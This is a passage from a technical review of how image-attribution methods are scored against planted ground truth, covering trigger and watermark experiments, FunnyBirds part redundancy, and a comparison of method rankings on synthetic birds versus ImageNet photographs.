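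The region may also be too small. Two of the four triggers that Casper and colleagues used work only on one class of image. For example, a green star makes the model classify a wallet as an orangutan but should not change its predictions for other objects. Because the prediction depends on both the star and the wallet, a correct map would mark both, but the mask contains only the star.

The planted evidence can also be redundant. FunnyBirds has 9 tails and 6 sets of wings, which give 54 combinations for 50 species. On average, a bird therefore shares both its tail and its wings with fewer than one other species, and a third part is usually enough to identify it. If the network can still classify the bird when any one part is missing, removing the parts one at a time may make every part look unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this test assumes a simplified model that treats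 each part separately.

Their scores for sufficient parts and preservation allow for such alternatives, but they can also reward a map for marking parts the network didn't use. Suppose the network identified a bird by its tail, wings and beak, and the map marks its feet, eyes and tail. If the marked parts are also enough to identify the species, the map gets full credit for sufficient parts. It may pass the preservation test too, since the network learned in training to classify birds from whatever parts were left.

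Attributions are even harder to score when the deciding evidence is the absence of a planted feature. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) planted a watermark in pictures of zebras. At the highest rates of planting, the network called every picture with the watermark a zebra and every picture without it a horse, so the watermark's absence decided the label of an unmarked picture. To account for such cases, *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) recommends scoring the whole area where the planted feature could have appeared, whether or not it did. In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every training image of a car had a white square planted in the corner, and Grad-CAM could point to that corner even when the square was missing.

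The zebra experiment also shows that attribution can be a poor guide to how much a network relies on a feature. As the experimenters watermarked more of the pictures, the accuracy gap between marked and unmarked test images grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. Over the same range, the watermark's average attribution rank among 12 image segments rose only from about 2.3 to 1.5. The maps were useful for detecting the shortcut early, but they barely distinguished slight reliance on it from total reliance.

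The 2021 paper suggests controlling how much the network relies on the planted feature by reassigning labels so that the original image content no longer predicts the class well. The network then has to use the planted feature to get high accuracy. This makes the ground truth more reliable, but the task becomes less like ordinary classification.

### Do the rankings hold on photographs?

FunnyBirds and the August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues both tested ViT-B/16, and they have six methods in common. The table compares completeness on FunnyBirds, which is defined for all six, with the pointing game against boxes on ImageNet photographs, where chance is 0.59:

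| Method | FunnyBirds, completeness | Photographs, pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Attention rollout | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Input x Gradient | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The rank correlation between the birds and the photographs is about 0.28, which is too weak to mean much with six methods. LIME does well on both and Input x Gradient does badly on both. The clearest disagreement is over Integrated Gradients, which comes second on the birds but barely exceeds chance on the photographs. Some findings carry over. For example, Chefer-LRP beats Integrated Gradients on FunnyBirds, as it did on both the grids and the boxes that Wróbel and colleagues used for the original ViT.

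The disagreement may have causes other than the synthetic images. FunnyBirds sums signed attribution over each part, so noise can cancel out, whereas the pointing game uses only the highest value after the signs have been removed. The summing probably helps Integrated Gradients on FunnyBirds. The two studies also applied Grad-CAM at different points in the network.

Hesse and colleagues have exact masks for every bird, so an experimenter could run the ordinary pointing game on the same images and the same ViT. If Integrated Gradients then fell to near chance, Hesse and colleagues' score would explain its high rank. If it stayed near the top, the difference from other benchmarks would more likely come from the images or the training. *AttributionLab* (2023) presents its fully synthetic tests as a controlled check before deployment and acknowledges that they may look primitive beside real data.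 Hesse and colleagues recommend running a benchmark on natural photographs alongside theirs.
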